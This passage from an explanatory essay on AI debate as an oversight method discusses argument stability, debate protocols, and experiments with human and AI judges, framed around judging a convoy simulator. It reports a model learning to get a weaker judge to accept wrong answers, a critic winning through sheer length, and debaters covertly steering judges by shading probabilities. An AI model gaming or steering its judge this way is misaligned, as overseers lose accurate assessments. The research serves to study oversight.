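P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all *n* of its steps to hold is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 1/*n* chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is *n*.

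The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. In the corrected version, the estimator can beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable. But an unstable true argument also loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

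*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that lets the opponent challenge an argument's stability. One debater splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with higher odds for the parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part.

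Suppose a debater says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support a claim, when most don't. At least a quarter of the papers cited as support must then be false examples, so an opponent who checks one of them at random has at least a 25% chance of finding one. If the debater had said 50 of 99, a single false example could reverse the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the opponent object to an argument that relies on such a narrow majority instead.

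The opponent can expose a false claim without knowing where the flaw is. In a debate with *d* rounds of splitting, it succeeds with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, and the judge can repeat the debate to improve the odds. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing the flaw, and 200 debates have a 96% chance. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions.

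Their guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee from prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. The difference matters to an official who has only one convoy to send.

### How many modelling choices can a verdict rest on?

Whether a simulated failure meets the stability condition depends largely on how badly the plan fails. Suppose the critic took the 40 crossing times from videos of 40 loaded trucks in the last flood, and misreading a video could add at most half an hour to a crossing time. In the run that ends at hour 57, the convoy misses its deadline by nine hours, so it would arrive on time only if at least 18 of the readings were wrong. The table shows how the official's task grows as the miss gets smaller.

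| Simulated arrival | Misread recordings needed to rescue the plan | *ρ* | Recordings to watch for a 95% chance of finding an error, if the plan would really work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 57 | 18 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Hour 51 | 6 | 6.7 | 15 |
| Hour 48.5 | 1 | 40 | 38 |

A large miss is therefore both more convincing and easier to check. But the verdict also depends on assumptions that no margin protects, such as the assumption that crossings will take as long in this flood as in the last one. Each assumption that could save the plan just by being wrong adds 1 to *ρ*. With 50 of them, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the stability bound guarantees nothing, because 50 × 2% is 100%. Even if the errors were independent, there would be only a 36% chance that all 50 assumptions held.

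So a verdict that rests on many small modelling choices meets the condition only if it would still hold if several of them were wrong. Verdicts from detailed simulators often won't meet it, and *ρ* may be impractical to calculate. The crossing times add up, but when the choices interact, the planner may have to consider every set of errors that could change the outcome, and 50 choices form more than a quadrillion sets.

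The critic can get round this in at least two ways. It can set doubtful inputs to values that favour the plan and show that the convoy is still late, so that those inputs no longer need to be exactly right. Or it can abandon the detailed run and argue from a cause that the official can confirm directly, such as a shortage of trucks. That argument might rest on only two or three claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a debater needs to find only one stable argument, even if most of its arguments are unstable.

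An official who rejects an unstable argument from the critic shouldn't conclude that the plan will work, because the planner's argument may depend on just as many assumptions. If neither side has a stable argument, the debate hasn't settled the question, and the official should look for new evidence.

### When does a critic help the judge?

These theorems assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Experiments show how far real judges use what debaters tell them, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier studies found judges less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

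In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, a strong AI model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic using the same model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also reviewed some of its correct verdicts to see whether it had checked the answer itself.

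| Stronger model and judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic (points) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

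The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by giving the judge grounds to reject wrong answers. The gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B judges did no better with a critic and checked less, because they summarised its objections instead of verifying them. But in those two pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, so it's unclear from five pairings which problem mattered more.

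In the three pairings that benefited, a full debate led to the same verdict as a single objection from the critic 94% to 99% of the time. An official could therefore start by asking the critic for its best objection and checking it, rather than hearing several rounds of argument. Later rounds may still matter in a dispute about a simulator, because they let the two sides narrow the dispute to one step. A debate about a short program may not need that narrowing.

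### Fact checks that mislead

Checking a few facts can also make a judge's decisions worse. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, two copies of a language model debated questions about fictional countries. The judge couldn't see the descriptions of the countries, but could ask another model whether they supported a debater's statement. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

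| Questions allowed | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The stronger judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20 questions, though this was in only 39 debates instead of 318. In about 60% of the cases where checking changed its verdict from right to wrong, the fact-checking model had called an at least roughly true statement by the honest side false. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that an official body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The body had paid, but the text didn't mention whether there was a dispute, and the checker answered no. The weaker judge mostly went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, then trusting that side's whole argument.

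The convoy official could easily make both mistakes. The official may confirm the critic's claim that the bridge is four metres wide and then be more inclined to believe that the trucks will be late, although the width has no bearing on the dispute. Or the official may ask the bridge engineer whether crossings "always take an hour", hear "no", and reject the critic's argument, which required only that crossings take an hour on average. Before asking a question, the official should write down which side each answer would favour and by how much, and should drop the question if neither answer would favour either side.

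### People and AI models as judges

Official bodies might want AI models to judge such debates, since people are slow and expensive. The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some reason for caution. It tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance.

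People's accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. Debate helped correct such beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin. An official who decided on a convoy after reading one short debate would often be wrong.

Combining several people's answers worked better. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing it afterwards did not improve accuracy further. A district with three or more officials could therefore have each official read the debate and vote separately before any discussion.

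Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models were far more accurate than the human judges, but may have already known more about the topics. That advantage would shrink in a dispute about a particular bridge in a particular flood. These results are a reason to test whether debate improves an AI judge's accuracy on similar disputes before relying on that judge.

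### Honest debaters can still steer a judge

A debater trained against a judge may learn what persuades that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the trained model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable and raised the trained model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%.

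In early versions of the debate without a word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. A simulator gives a critic an almost endless supply of logs, maps and charts, so the official can limit what each side shows the judge while keeping the full log for anyone who wants to search it.

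A debater can also influence a judge without lying or winning unfairly. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in a formal model that a debater can slightly shade the probabilities it reports and still win as often as it needs to. The transcript then carries information about a question that nobody is debating. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Nobody has yet tested this result on human judges or language models.

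For example, a critic might correctly argue that the convoy will be late, but take every example of a slow truck from one haulage company. The official would reach the right verdict but might also distrust that company, without having seen any evidence about its competitors. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for small discrepancies that persist across rounds, which reduces the opportunity for steering but doesn't eliminate it. In the convoy debate, the planner could ask for the times of all the trucks, rather than just those the critic selected.

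### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked a debate judge whether a simulator's prediction would come true. The closest is *Debate2Create* (2025), in which language models argue about the body and controls of a simulated robot. A panel of AI judges comments on the designs, but the simulator's scores decide which one wins, so the debaters and judges don't have to consider whether the simulator is right.

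Existing debate experiments use questions with known answers, which researchers can look up or a program can check. They suggest that a critic is most useful when the judge verifies its claims, and that a few badly chosen checks can do harm. They can't show how well a judge would tell a real failure from a false alarm, since none of their judges had to decide whether to trust a simulator.

Researchers could study this using failures that someone has both simulated and tried to reproduce physically, such as the drone faults and the rover tests. Two debaters would get the simulator and its output, and a judge would decide whether the real machine had failed too. A second judge would see only the simulated failure, to show what the debate added. The cases would need to include plenty of false alarms. Nearly all the simulated failures in the rover tests recurred on the real rover, so a judge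 who believed every one would usually be right without hearing the debate.
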